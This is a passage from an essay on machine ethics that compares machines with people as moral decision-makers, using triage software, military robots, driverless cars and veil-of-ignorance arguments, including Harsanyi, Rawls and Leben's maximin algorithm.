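It follows that refusing the machine requires a reason beyond the fact that it is a machine. There may well be such a reason, so the argument does not show that the hospital should use the machine. Patients might want to talk to a person, the staff might lose skills they need when the power fails, or the machine might repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it.

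The "nobody worse" claim can be false even when software makes fewer mistakes than a person. In the earlier example, the software let a pushy patient go ahead of a sicker one in 8 of every 100 busy hours, compared with 12 for the receptionist. It might avoid seven of her mistakes but make three that she would not have made, leaving the sicker patients in those three hours worse off.

The hospital can answer that nobody knows in advance which hours those will be, so every patient has a better chance with the software. This is a good answer if the software's mistakes are spread evenly across patients. But suppose the sicker patient speaks fluent English in 90 percent of busy hours, and the software fails such patients 6 percent of the time and everyone else 26 percent of the time. Its overall failure rate is still 8 percent. The receptionist failed both groups 12 percent of the time, so patients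 who struggle with English were better off before, and the replacement argument gives them no reason to accept the software.

Sometimes the machine replaces another machine. Allen and Wallach started from the observation that most machines making harmful decisions had no means of taking the harm into account. If a hospital's current software sorts patients by arrival time, a program that also takes chest pain into account could be a clear improvement, and judging this doesn't require a standard for how moral a human receptionist is.

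The best-known instance of the replacement argument is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's claim that military robots might behave more ethically than human soldiers. Allen described Arkin's book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, as the first to provide a design specification for robots capable of lethal force.

When a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint, for example, a frightened soldier may fire because waiting two more seconds could cost him his life. A robot can wait, since the army loses only a machine if the driver is a bomber. It also won't shoot to avenge a dead friend. If the army is going to guard the road anyway, and a robot would shoot fewer innocent drivers, insisting on a soldier means that more innocent drivers die. Arkin claims that robots *might* behave better, however, and the argument supports using a particular robot only once there is good evidence that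 it does.

### Whether the person was allowed to act that way

A receptionist might let a patient through because she is ten hours into her shift and he is shouting at her. Most people would excuse her, but they wouldn't say she did the right thing. Software doesn't get tired or intimidated, so a manufacturer that deliberately built in her rate of mistakes could not use the same excuse.

A person can also have a full justification that a machine lacks. A soldier may fire to save his own life, but a robot has no life to save. At a checkpoint where nobody else is at risk, a robot that fired whenever a soldier did would kill some drivers whom only a person in danger is entitled to kill. The robot therefore has to behave better than a blameless soldier to be blameless itself. This fits well with Arkin's claim, because he thinks robots could be good at holding fire, but it counts against treating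 the soldier's conduct as the standard.

If the receptionist's conduct is unacceptable, the hospital can still argue that the software is a lesser evil, but this doesn't show that 8 bad hours are acceptable or that the hospital is excused from hiring a nurse.

### Whether the situations match

A comparison between a machine and a person may not hold once the machine is in use, because people use machines differently from how they use other people. Allen remarks that someone on the front line may find it attractive to send a robot into a cave with authorisation to kill anything that moves. A commander sending soldiers might have told them to call out first. The robot could follow its orders as closely as any soldier and still kill a family sheltering there.

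Commanders might also order more raids if they could send robots instead of risking soldiers. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill someone in 4 of every 100 raids, and a commander orders 50 raids a year, so they wrongly kill two people a year. If robots do so in only 2 of every 100 raids, but the commander now orders 200 a year, they wrongly kill four people a year, twice as many as the soldiers did, even though they behave better in each raid.

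The same act can have a different effect when a machine performs it. Allen discusses Kismet, a robot built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could respond to a sad face by looking sad. He worries that people will assume it has more empathy than it does, which is dangerous if it can't help them deal with whatever is making them sad. A nurse who looks sad at a patient's bedside can also notice that he has stopped eating and fetch a doctor, so comparing only the robot's expression with the nurse's would miss this difference.

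None of this defeats the replacement argument, but it means an examiner has to compare the whole arrangement with the machine, including the orders people give it and how often they use it, against the whole arrangement without it.

### Whether anyone is still responsible

The main reply to Arkin is that nobody may be answerable for what a robot does. An army can put a soldier on trial for shooting a family at a checkpoint. If a robot shoots them instead, the programmer may never have foreseen the situation, the commander may have had every reason to expect the robot to hold fire, and punishing the robot seems to have little point.

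Some philosophers think a machine could be blameworthy. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* describes Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a narrow, dark lane and runs him over because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Travis is blameworthy because his conduct shows ruthless indifference to the man, and the paper argues that the behaviour of some realistic AI systems can also express a lack of good will.

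That may be right about blame, but the dead man's family would want more than an accurate description of the taxi's attitude. They can take Travis to court, and he may come to regret what he did. If they blame a self-driving taxi, they still need to know who told it to maximise profit.

The two conclusions that people draw from a pass are in tension. *When is any agent a moral agent?* defines moral agency as the context in which others can appropriately hold an agent responsible for its actions, and rejects the moral Turing test as a litmus test for it. On that definition, a company that persuaded the public that its taxi was a moral agent would also have partly shifted the blame onto the taxi. Allen takes seriously the complaint that calling machines "agents" helps people abdicate responsibility, though he hopes that the word "artificial" will make users more cautious. A hospital that wants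 to use triage software can avoid the problem by calling the software a tool and naming a manager who is responsible for the queue and has the authority to switch the software off.

An army could name an officer in the same way, but it may be unfair to punish an officer for a shooting she could not foresee or prevent. Arkin's defenders can reply that a driver would rather survive than have someone to prosecute for his death. This reply is persuasive if robots would kill far fewer innocent people than soldiers do. If they would kill just as many, using them would lose accountability without saving any lives, and the army has a good reason to keep the soldiers.

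## The case for a higher standard than human conduct

An army that gives up accountability by replacing soldiers with robots can reasonably ask for better conduct in return. Some writers think other machines should also behave better than people. Allen, Varner and Zinser themselves worried that human behaviour is so far from ideal that a machine could pass the comparative test and still fall well short of what its users want. DeBaets (2014) restates the worry in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good*, arguing that people often act immorally and might not accept some of their own behaviour from a machine.

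Gerdes and Øhrstrøm argue that a test which lets a machine be as fallible as people is too lenient, and that robots should outperform people, mainly for safety. People depend on what robots do for them, so they want reliable robots that, unlike humans, don't get distracted by irrelevant observations when deciding how to act.

A hospital receptionist who lets a man jump the queue because he is shouting has been swayed by a distraction. But if he is shouting because his blood sugar is dangerously low, the shouting is the most relevant fact. Software can't ignore distractions unless it can tell which facts are distractions, and nobody can list them all in advance. This is one form of what AI researchers call the frame problem, and it is one reason Gerdes and Øhrstrøm doubt that any system could pass in every setting, though they still treat perfect judgement as the ideal. That ideal can guide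 designers, but if it were the pass mark, every machine would fail and the hospital would continue to rely on an imperfect human receptionist.

Requiring the software to do better than people is more realistic. But its fallibility alone doesn't justify that requirement, since the hospital already accepts a fallible receptionist. A higher standard has to be justified by a relevant difference between the software and the receptionist.

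### Excuses

Machines don't have the fear and exhaustion that excuse some of what soldiers and receptionists do. DeBaets adds that programmers can make sure machines never act out of greed or lust.

In the earlier example, the receptionist had 12 bad hours in every 100 and the software had 8. Suppose the hospital finds that she was exhausted or intimidated in 7 of her 12, and that in the other 5 the symptoms would have misled a competent nurse too. Most people would excuse the 7. None of the software's 8 came from exhaustion or fear, so if the hospital leaves out the excused hours, the software has the worse record, 8 to 5. Patients are still better off with the software, because all 12 of the receptionist's bad hours affect them, including the excused ones.

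Both counts are correct. The hospital can use the second to decide whom to put on the desk tonight, while the first is more useful for judging the manufacturer, which should fix whatever it can. A lack of excuses is therefore a good reason to demand improvement, but not to keep a receptionist who does more harm.

Machines also have their own weaknesses. DeBaets expects artificial moral agents to take situations too literally, to miss deception or body language, and sometimes to get stuck reprioritising when they should act. If the software has no camera and so overlooks a patient who has turned grey, it could hardly have done otherwise. But someone decided not to fit a camera, so the question becomes whether the designer has a good excuse.

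A machine can also acquire a human fault without the feeling that causes it in people. If engineers train the software on the receptionist's past decisions, it may learn to let shouting patients through, even though it can't be frightened and so lacks her excuse. An examiner could reasonably set a stricter limit on such lapses, even if the software is allowed to match a person's error rate when symptoms are misleading.

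### Time to reflect

Designers also have far more time to decide than the people their systems replace. Allen and colleagues imagine a driverless train that detects five workers on one track and a child on the other, and ask whether the system should take this into account. A human driver would have a second or two to react, and most people would forgive her if she froze. Engineers have months to consult ethicists, run thousands of simulations and revise their choices, so a bad rule is harder to forgive than a driver's mistake.

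But the engineers may never have considered the situation the train ends up in. Allen and colleagues point out that hundreds of engineers can contribute to one machine, with different companies building different components, so perhaps no person or group fully understands how the whole system will respond to new inputs. If a landslide blocks the signal on the day a school party is crossing the line, the engineers may not have made any decision about that case in advance that anyone could criticise. Their extra time to think justifies a higher standard for situations they could have foreseen. The test has to be what they *could* have foreseen, because otherwise a company could avoid the higher standard by foreseeing less.

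Reflection might also take a machine too far ahead of the people who use it. *Taking Turing by surprise* (Delacroix, 2018) argues that habits underlie most human values, and that people often change their moral views only when something surprises them enough to disturb those habits. Giving up a habit takes effort and can be painful. Machines have no habits in this sense, so they might move ahead of people morally. Engineers could correct a difference in speed by slowing the machines down, but Delacroix worries more that machines would change their views by an entirely different process, and would probably end up with views that people couldn't understand. She thinks this prospect is reason enough to doubt that autonomous moral agents are desirable, and prefers systems that support human decisions and regularly jolt people out of their "moral torpor".

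Suppose triage software starts prioritizing patients from the poorest streets because they have waited longest for everything else in their lives. Unless the software can justify this in terms the staff understand, they have no way to tell whether it is a moral discovery or a bug. This is a serious objection to machines that revise their own values. It has much less force where people already agree on what better conduct would be, because everyone would understand why it was better if the software overlooked fewer heart attacks.

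### Correlated errors

A machine that makes mistakes no more often than people do can still be more dangerous, because every copy can make the same mistake at once.

Suppose a different receptionist at each of 1,000 hospitals makes one hard triage decision a night, each with an independent 1 percent chance of getting it wrong. On average they make 10 errors a night, and the number varies little, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.

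Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals use the same software, and on one night in 100 a fault makes every copy decide wrongly. The average is still 10 errors a night, but it comes from 99 nights with no errors and one night with 1,000. The standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or nearly 100.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two of *n* deciders, and each errs with probability *p*, the standard deviation is

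√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)).

Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it from about 3 to about 10.

The spread matters when other people can correct only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose specialists can rescue up to 30 wrongly triaged patients a night. The receptionists would wrongly triage more than 30 less than once in ten million nights, so almost every patient they failed would recover. The software would leave 970 patients without help on its one bad night, an average of 9.7 per night of use.

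A shared fault also removes a patient's chance of a second opinion. If she visits three hospitals, the chance that three independent receptionists all get her case wrong is one in a million. If all three hospitals use the same software, the chance is one in 100.

A comparative test could easily miss this. If the examiner draws all the pairs from one ordinary night, the software will look flawless no matter how many pairs there are.

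Yet a stricter standard for each decision is an inefficient remedy. If the fault struck once in 200 nights instead of once in 100, the software would make only half as many errors as the receptionists, but it would still leave an average of nearly five patients a night without help. Hospitals would do better to use different programs, try each update in ten hospitals first, and have a nurse ready to take over. Shared software also has an advantage, because an engineer who finds the fault can correct it everywhere by morning. People's errors can be correlated too. If receptionists across the country assume that anyone with slurred speech is drunk, they will all send stroke patients with that symptom to the back of the queue, and retraining them could take years.

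### The cost of waiting for better machines

A higher standard takes longer to meet, and people keep making the decisions in the meantime. Driverless cars are the best-studied example. DeBaets quotes a programmer on Google's self-driving project who wanted to develop robotic cars "because I'm a terrible driver".

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives over the long run in every scenario they explored, and hundreds of thousands more in some.

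Suppose, for simplicity, that human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and that cars 10 percent safer could replace all those drivers today. Cars that are 90 percent safer will be ready in ten years. Using the first cars now would save 4,000 lives a year, or 40,000 over the decade. If the better cars would arrive on time regardless, waiting for them would save no additional lives. If experience on the road helps engineers improve the cars, waiting would lose even more lives.

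But early use could delay the better cars, for example if a scandal frightened off investors. Each year of delay would lead to 32,000 more deaths, because the better cars would save 36,000 lives a year and the first ones save only 4,000. A delay of more than 15 months would therefore outweigh the benefit of starting early.

One such scandal happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. An attentive driver would have known someone was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The scandal ended Cruise's programme, but other companies carried on with the technology.

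The average driver is also a poor benchmark for many people, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If a careful driver has half the average risk of causing a death, a self-driving car that is 10 percent safer than average is 80 percent more dangerous than she is. She has good reason to want a higher standard before she lets a car drive for her, although many people who consider themselves careful drivers are wrong.

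People ask for much more than a 10 percent improvement. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) and concluded that driverless cars would need to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for the public to tolerate the risk. That means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths, close to the middle of RAND's three policies. The survey is good evidence of what the public would tolerate, but it doesn't show that respondents had considered how many people would die while they waited for cars that safe.

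Some driverless cars may already meet that demand, at least for injuries. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles in four American areas with benchmarks for human drivers in the same places. Their 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* reported 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The differences are large, but the study was done by the company's own researchers and covers only places where it chose to operate. Waymo's cars also hadn't driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so average drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over 56.7 million miles. The cars would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death for researchers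 to be 95 percent confident that their rate was lower.

A good safety record doesn't always win people over. Engineers had long insisted that driverless trains, which the London Underground first tested in 1964, were safer than those with human drivers. Yet in 2006 Allen and colleagues were sure that most passengers would still prefer human judgement in some crises, including some that raised ethical questions. Those passengers could accept the crash statistics and still object, because the statistics don't measure how well a machine would choose between hitting workers and hitting a child.

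A government could avoid both a low standard and a long wait by allowing cars that are clearly safer than the drivers they replace, then requiring every company to improve its cars each year or take them off the road. RAND's argument is a strong reason not to require a high standard before cars are allowed, but it isn't a reason to let companies stop improving them afterward.

### When the human is a hero

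The every-case reading seems to require machines to match the best thing that anyone ever does. Even someone who wants machines to behave better than people might not want that.

Suppose a courier passes a burning house and sees a child at an upstairs window. She calls the fire brigade, then runs inside and brings the child out, but is badly burned. In an identical fire, a delivery robot calls the fire brigade, sounds its alarm to wake the neighbours and waits outside. Judges who compare the two will probably call the robot less moral, so it fails the test. But if a second courier had done the same as the robot, most people would say he had done nothing wrong.

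Philosophers call the first courier's act **supererogatory**, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone. On the every-case reading, the robot must act heroically whenever the human it is compared with does, even though no courier is required to.

The natural fix is to limit the rule to duties, so that the machine fails only if it neglects a duty that the person fulfilled. The robot then passes, because it had a duty to call for help but not to run into the fire.

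This works only if the robot and the courier have the same duties, and here they probably don't. The courier is allowed to stay outside because going in could kill her. The robot, like the one at the checkpoint, has no life to lose. If it can climb the stairs and carry a child, the main risk is that its owner loses a machine, and few people would think that too high a price for a child's life. An act that is heroic for a person can therefore be a minimum requirement for a machine.

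The owner's interests still count. Allen and colleagues ask whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid even if this delays its work for its owner, and whether the owner should control this with a setting. Letting the owner choose whether the robot carries a stranger's shopping upstairs seems reasonable, but letting him choose whether it rescues children from fires does not.

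The repair also does not cover duties that leave people free to choose when to fulfil them. Kant called these imperfect duties, and helping others is the standard example. A courier does nothing wrong by driving past one old man struggling with his shopping, but she does if she drives past every such person for thirty years. Suppose couriers stop for one in ten of them and the robot never stops. Over 1,000 encounters the couriers help 100 people and the robot helps none, yet no single comparison shows the robot neglecting a duty, because stopping was optional each time. The examiner can detect this failing only by looking at the whole record, as the aggregate reading requires.

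If the every-case reading is limited to duties, it doesn't demand heroism, but the duties have to be the robot's own. To identify them, the examiner has to ask what the child in the window and the owner could each fairly expect of the robot, because watching couriers won't reveal its duties. The examiner still needs an aggregate comparison for everything optional.

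## Deciding what is acceptable from behind a veil of ignorance

The child at the window wants the robot to come in and get her, and the owner wants his robot back undamaged. If an examiner asks them what the robot should do, each has a reason to give a self-interested answer. One way to avoid this is to ask what they would want if they didn't know which of the two they would be. Philosophers call this a **veil of ignorance**.

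### Hiding the agent and hiding the people affected

The moral Turing test also withholds information from the judge, who isn't told which agent is the machine. This kind of blinding has enough in common with the veil that *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on both the veil and psychological research on deliberate ignorance. But the veil hides whom an act will affect rather than who acted, and it corrects a different fault.

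Blinding protects a machine from a judge's prejudice against machines, but her verdict still depends on her other opinions. Suppose she believes that hospitals should see local people before foreigners. She reads about one agent that put a local man with a sprained wrist ahead of a foreign woman with chest pain, and another that did the opposite, and she calls the second agent less moral. The blinding worked, since she didn't know which agent was the machine. But it didn't give her a standard of right action, so she relied on her own bad one.

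Behind a veil, she would have to choose an order for the queue knowing that she might be the woman with chest pain. She could know all along that one of the agents was software. An examiner could also combine the two methods by having people choose a rule for the queue from behind a veil and then asking blinded judges which agent followed it more closely.

### Harsanyi's equal chance and Rawls's worst position

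The economist John Harsanyi proposed a simple version of the veil in 1953. The person choosing imagines having an equal chance of being anyone the choice affects. If *n* people would have levels of well-being *u*₁ to *uₙ*, a self-interested chooser picks the option with the highest average,

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ*) / *n*.

This leads to a form of utilitarianism, because a loss to one person is acceptable whenever it produces a larger total gain for others.

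John Rawls, who made the veil famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), hid more from the people behind it. They don't know their social status, race, gender, abilities or psychological dispositions, and have no basis for working out the odds of ending up in any position. Rawls argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule called **maximin** because it maximises the minimum of *u*₁ to *uₙ*. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes the choice to pessimism and an aversion to risk and ambiguity, which not everyone shares.

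Harsanyi objected that someone who always guarded against the worst possible outcome could never cross a street. Rawls thought this rule, called maximin, made sense not for everyday choices like that one but when people cannot estimate the odds, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and might find the worst results of the alternatives intolerable. Someone who gambled on a society with slavery and became a slave could not choose again. A hospital that has counted thousands of triage errors knows the odds, so at least one of Rawls's reasons for using maximin doesn't apply.

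Rawls also meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties and takes priority over the second. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over which institutions count as basic. Some philosophers include only those with legal powers of coercion, while others judge by how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. On the second view, software that helps courts decide who gets bail would probably count, but a delivery robot would not. Rawls did not design maximin for decisions about a single night in a hospital.

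### Choosing between a nurse and a program

Suppose a hospital can assign triage either to a nurse who misjudges 4 percent of all patients, or to a program that misjudges 1 percent of the majority, who make up 90 percent of patients, and 6 percent of the minority. The replacement argument can't settle the choice, because it requires that the machine treat nobody worse. Each version of the veil can settle it, but the two give different answers. The table shows the expected errors for 10,000 patients, and includes a third option in which the nurse sees only the minority.

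| Who decides | Errors among 9,000 majority patients | Errors among 1,000 minority patients | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 360 | 40 | 4% |
| Program | 90 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Program for the majority, nurse for the minority | 90 | 40 | 1.3% |

If the choice is between the nurse and the program, someone with an equal chance of being any patient would choose the program, which cuts their risk from 4 percent to 1.5 percent. Someone who considers only the worst-off group would choose the nurse, because the minority's risk is 4 percent with the nurse and 6 percent with the program.

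The program makes 270 fewer errors than the nurse among majority patients and 20 more among minority patients. The nurse is the better choice only if each additional error in the minority counts for more than 13.5 times as much as an error avoided in the majority. Harsanyi's version counts the errors equally, so it favours the program. Maximin would favour the nurse even if the program spared a million people in the majority. Many people's views are probably somewhere in between, so their choice would depend on how many errors each group would suffer.

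Rawls's own theory might not favour the nurse. His least advantaged are people with poor prospects in life, who need not be the people with the highest error rate at one desk. If the minority consists of rich tourists with private doctors, concern for the least advantaged gives them no special claim, whereas recent refugees would have a much stronger one.

The answer also depends on how the hospital groups its patients. The nurse's 4 percent is an average, and she might misjudge 10 percent of patients over eighty. If she does and the program doesn't, the worst-off group is among her patients, and maximin favours the program. If each group contains only one patient, that patient is judged either rightly or wrongly, so the worst position is to be misjudged, whether the nurse or the program decides. Somebody therefore has to decide which groups matter before anyone can identify the worst off.

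Both versions of the veil favour the third option, which has the lowest average risk and leaves the minority no worse off than before. A hospital should look for an arrangement like this before it argues about Rawls and Harsanyi. If the minority is an ethnic group, however, its members may resent being sent to a separate desk, even though they get better care there.

The nurse matters because she is one of the options, not because her conduct sets a standard. If a second program misjudged only half a percent of every group, nobody behind the veil would have a reason to prefer the first program just because it had passed a comparison with the nurse.

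### The girl in the river

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm take a harder case from the 2004 film *I, Robot*. After a car accident, Detective Spooner and a twelve-year-old girl are in danger of drowning in a river. Spooner is trying to save the girl when a robot rescues him instead, because it has calculated that he is more likely to survive. Spooner says the chances were 45 percent for him and 11 percent for the girl.

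If whoever the robot leaves behind is certain to die, its options are as follows.

| What the robot does | Spooner's chance | The girl's chance | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Spooner | 45% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Goes to the girl | 0% | 11% | 5.5% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 22.5% | 5.5% | 14% |
| Uses a lottery that equalises their chances | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

To give them equal chances of survival, the robot must go to Spooner with probability *p*, where 0.45*p* = 0.11(1 − *p*). This gives *p* = 0.11/0.56, or about 20 percent, so it would go to the girl about four times in five.

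Harsanyi's version clearly favours going to Spooner. The result for maximin depends on whether a chance in a lottery counts as a benefit. If it doesn't, the worst position is equally bad whichever way the robot goes, because one person is left with no hope. A tie-breaker based on the next-worst position then favours Spooner, because 45 percent is better than 11. If a chance does count, the best option for the worst off is the equalising lottery, which sends the robot to the girl four times out of five. Any change that helped one of them would take the other below 8.8 percent.

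The lottery cuts the chance that anyone survives from 45 percent to less than 18 percent, so a person who might be either Spooner or the girl would have a much better chance with the robot's rule. The lottery's appeal is that neither of them could complain of having had less of a chance than the other. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* describes egalitarian philosophers who would toss a coin to decide whether a lifeboat should save five people or one. In its survey, the overwhelming majority of respondents sent the boat to the five. The survey concerned numbers of people rather than odds of survival, but it suggests that most people wouldn't accept such a large drop in the chance of saving someone in order to make the chances equal.

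The girl's age doesn't change the calculation much either. Her chance of survival is about a quarter of Spooner's, so if he could expect another 40 years of life, rescuing her would save more expected years only if she had more than 160 left.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm nevertheless think a human would have gone to the girl, and that people can be right to reject the robot's choice. They draw on the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, who held that people depend on each other so much that they always have something of each other's lives in their hands. For Løgstrup, this creates a demand to act entirely for the other person's sake, and someone who helps only out of respect for a moral rule has not met it, however good the rule. He also thought ethics should remind people of the concerns they put aside when they act, even when they had excellent arguments for doing so. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude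 that any formal system of moral reasoning will have unacceptable consequences in some situation, because engineers cannot formalise all of human ethics.

This describes well what is chilling about the robot, which leaves a child to drown without any sense that it has put something aside. But Løgstrup's demand doesn't settle whom to save, because Spooner is drowning too and his life is just as much in the robot's hands. We also can't be sure that a human would have chosen the girl, since that claim comes mainly from Spooner, who has felt guilty about her ever since.

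Spooner's better complaint is that he wanted the robot to save the girl. People behind a veil could foresee that some adults would rather die than be rescued instead of a child, and could agree to a rule that lets an adult give up his place. The robot would then have gone to the girl, and the chance that someone survived would have fallen from 45 percent to 11, but Spooner would have chosen to bear that loss. This answers part of the objection without abandoning rules, although it doesn't help if the adult is unconscious.

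### What people choose in experiments

Psychologists have tested versions of Rawls's and Harsanyi's predictions about what people would choose. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. One group first said what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, then answered the ordinary version. A control group answered only the ordinary version.

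In the first stage, the push reduces a participant's risk of death from five in six to one in six. People who had done this exercise were then more likely to favour the push in the ordinary version, where their own lives were not at stake. Huang and colleagues found similar effects for a medical dilemma, a policy on self-driving cars and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. They also ruled out some other explanations, including that thinking about probabilities was enough to change people's answers.

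The veil can also counteract self-interest. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people in one study and 1,276 in another whether younger patients should have priority for ventilators (*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, 2021). Older participants tended to oppose this, but reasoning from behind the veil reversed their opposition.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. That conclusion is too strong. The researchers told participants to assume an equal chance of being each person affected, so the experiments used Harsanyi's veil from the start. The footbridge dilemma is also a poor test of Harsanyi against Rawls. Somebody dies whether or not the man is pushed, so maximin produces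 a tie. A tie-breaker that looks at the next-worst-off person favours pushing, because that person then lives. Someone who cared only about the worst off could therefore push the man, though Rawls's principle of basic liberties might still forbid it.

People choose differently when some of the people affected start out with less. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five studies based on a tree-harvesting game. Each participant joined a group of four, in which some had much denser fields than others, and earned a bonus for each tree. An AI assistant could either maximise the number of trees collected, which meant helping players with the best fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Some participants chose between these principles before learning which field they would have, and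 the rest chose afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were about nine times as high behind the veil as without it. In the next three, they were between two and five times as high. Participants also tended to stick to their choice. In the second study, they were later given a new field and asked to choose again. Among those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now earn more by switching, 66 percent of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of the others.

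Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains these choices better than caution does. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and mentions of fairness for about 51 percent. However, participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a choice made for another reason. The fifth study found no significant effect of the veil on choices when the principles were called "Principle A" and "Principle B". The usual description, which refers to "the players who are most disadvantaged", may have prompted some of the generosity. It can't have produced the whole effect, because the participants who knew their fields read the same words.

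Both research teams gave participants only two options. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) added a third. They told 239 Italians that a self-driving car was about to crash, and that they might be its passenger or one of three pedestrians. The car could protect the passenger, save as many people as possible, or share out the risk so that the person in most danger had a better chance.

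| What the car does | Passenger's chance | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| Saves the most people | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% |
| Shares the risk (maximin) | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% |

When participants saw only the four percentages for each option, without knowing which belonged to the passenger, 64 percent chose to save the most people and 33 percent chose maximin. When the table named the roles but participants did not yet know their own, the figures were 52 and 42 percent. Bruno and colleagues had predicted more maximin choices under the first veil, which was meant to resemble Rawls's, than under the second, which was meant to resemble Harsanyi's. Everyone saw the two versions in the same order, which may have contributed to the shift.

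The average chance of survival is 52 percent under maximin and 74.5 percent under the option that saves the most people, a much larger gap than Bruno and colleagues suggest when they describe the first as just below the second. It is striking that a third or more of the participants chose maximin even though it lowers the average chance of survival so much. Neither Rawls nor Harsanyi seems to have described how everyone thinks.

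A veil of ignorance is supposed to prevent the kind of disagreement that arose once participants learned their roles, when 72 percent of the pedestrians but only 28 percent of the passengers wanted the car to save the most people.

### Leben's rule for self-driving cars

The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed building maximin into machines. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes a car that estimates each person's chance of survival under every action open to it, and then takes the action a self-interested person would agree to from a fair bargaining position. His book *Ethics for Robots* applies the approach to search-and-rescue drones as well. Leben wants engineers to work directly on the problem that human moral psychology evolved to solve, which is cooperation among self-interested beings, rather than simulate that psychology. A machine built this way could behave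 as no human driver would, so judges might well call it less moral, but for Leben that wouldn't show it was wrong.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes, the passenger has a 99 percent chance of survival and each pedestrian has 5 percent. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has 1 percent and each pedestrian has 99. The algorithm picks the action whose lowest chance of survival is higher. Since 5 percent is higher than 1, the car brakes. Leben added two steps to Rawls's rule for breaking ties. When the lowest chances are equal, the algorithm compares the next-lowest, and if the actions remain tied throughout, it chooses at random.

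On average, 1.19 people survive if the car brakes and 3.97 if it swerves, so the car gives up nearly three lives to raise the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points. If the passenger had a 5 percent chance of surviving a crash into the wall and the pedestrians had a 1 percent chance of surviving being hit, the car would swerve. A passenger could therefore gain by taking off his seat belt, because the car protects whoever is in most danger. Leben replies that such dilemmas are rare and that a seat belt is still worth wearing for all the other crashes. This is a good answer to the seat belt problem, but it doesn't address the lives lost by braking in the original case.

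Leben replies that people who really didn't know who they would be might prefer maximin, and that any moral rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second reply could be used to defend almost any rule, including one that always protected the richest person on the road. The first reply is more important, and the philosopher Geoff Keeling argued against it in 2018.

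Keeling's argument uses a standard assumption about rational choice called the Archimedean property. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to B when A comes with some *sufficiently small* risk of C. For example, someone who would rather have a well-paid job than a badly paid one should take the well-paid job even if she has a one in a billion chance of dying on the way to the interview.

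Maximin breaks this rule. A person with an equal chance of being anyone in the example would have a 79 percent chance of survival if the car swerved and 24 percent if it braked. With 99 pedestrians instead of four, the figures would be 98 percent and 6 percent. She would have only a one in a hundred chance of being the passenger, but the algorithm would still brake, however many pedestrians there were. It is very hard to believe that a self-interested person would agree to this.

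The algorithm also behaves strangely as the car's information improves. If the car knew for certain that braking would kill all four pedestrians and swerving would kill only the passenger, the lowest chance of survival would be zero either way. The tie-breaker would then make it swerve, because the next-worst-off person would live. A few percentage points of uncertainty are enough to make it brake and hit the four pedestrians instead.

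Keeling adds that Rawls's theory concerns *primary goods*, which are things that people want whatever else they want. Survival is one of these, but it isn't obvious that a chance of survival is. These are strong reasons to reject maximin for choices between risks of death, but they do little to weaken Rawls's own theory, because he never proposed applying maximin to car crashes.

### Special obligations

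A father at the river can try to save either his daughter, who has an 11 percent chance of surviving, or a stranger, who has a 45 percent chance. Most people think he may go to his daughter, and many would think less of him if he didn't. But if he had to decide from behind a veil that hides who is related to whom, it seems he should save the stranger.

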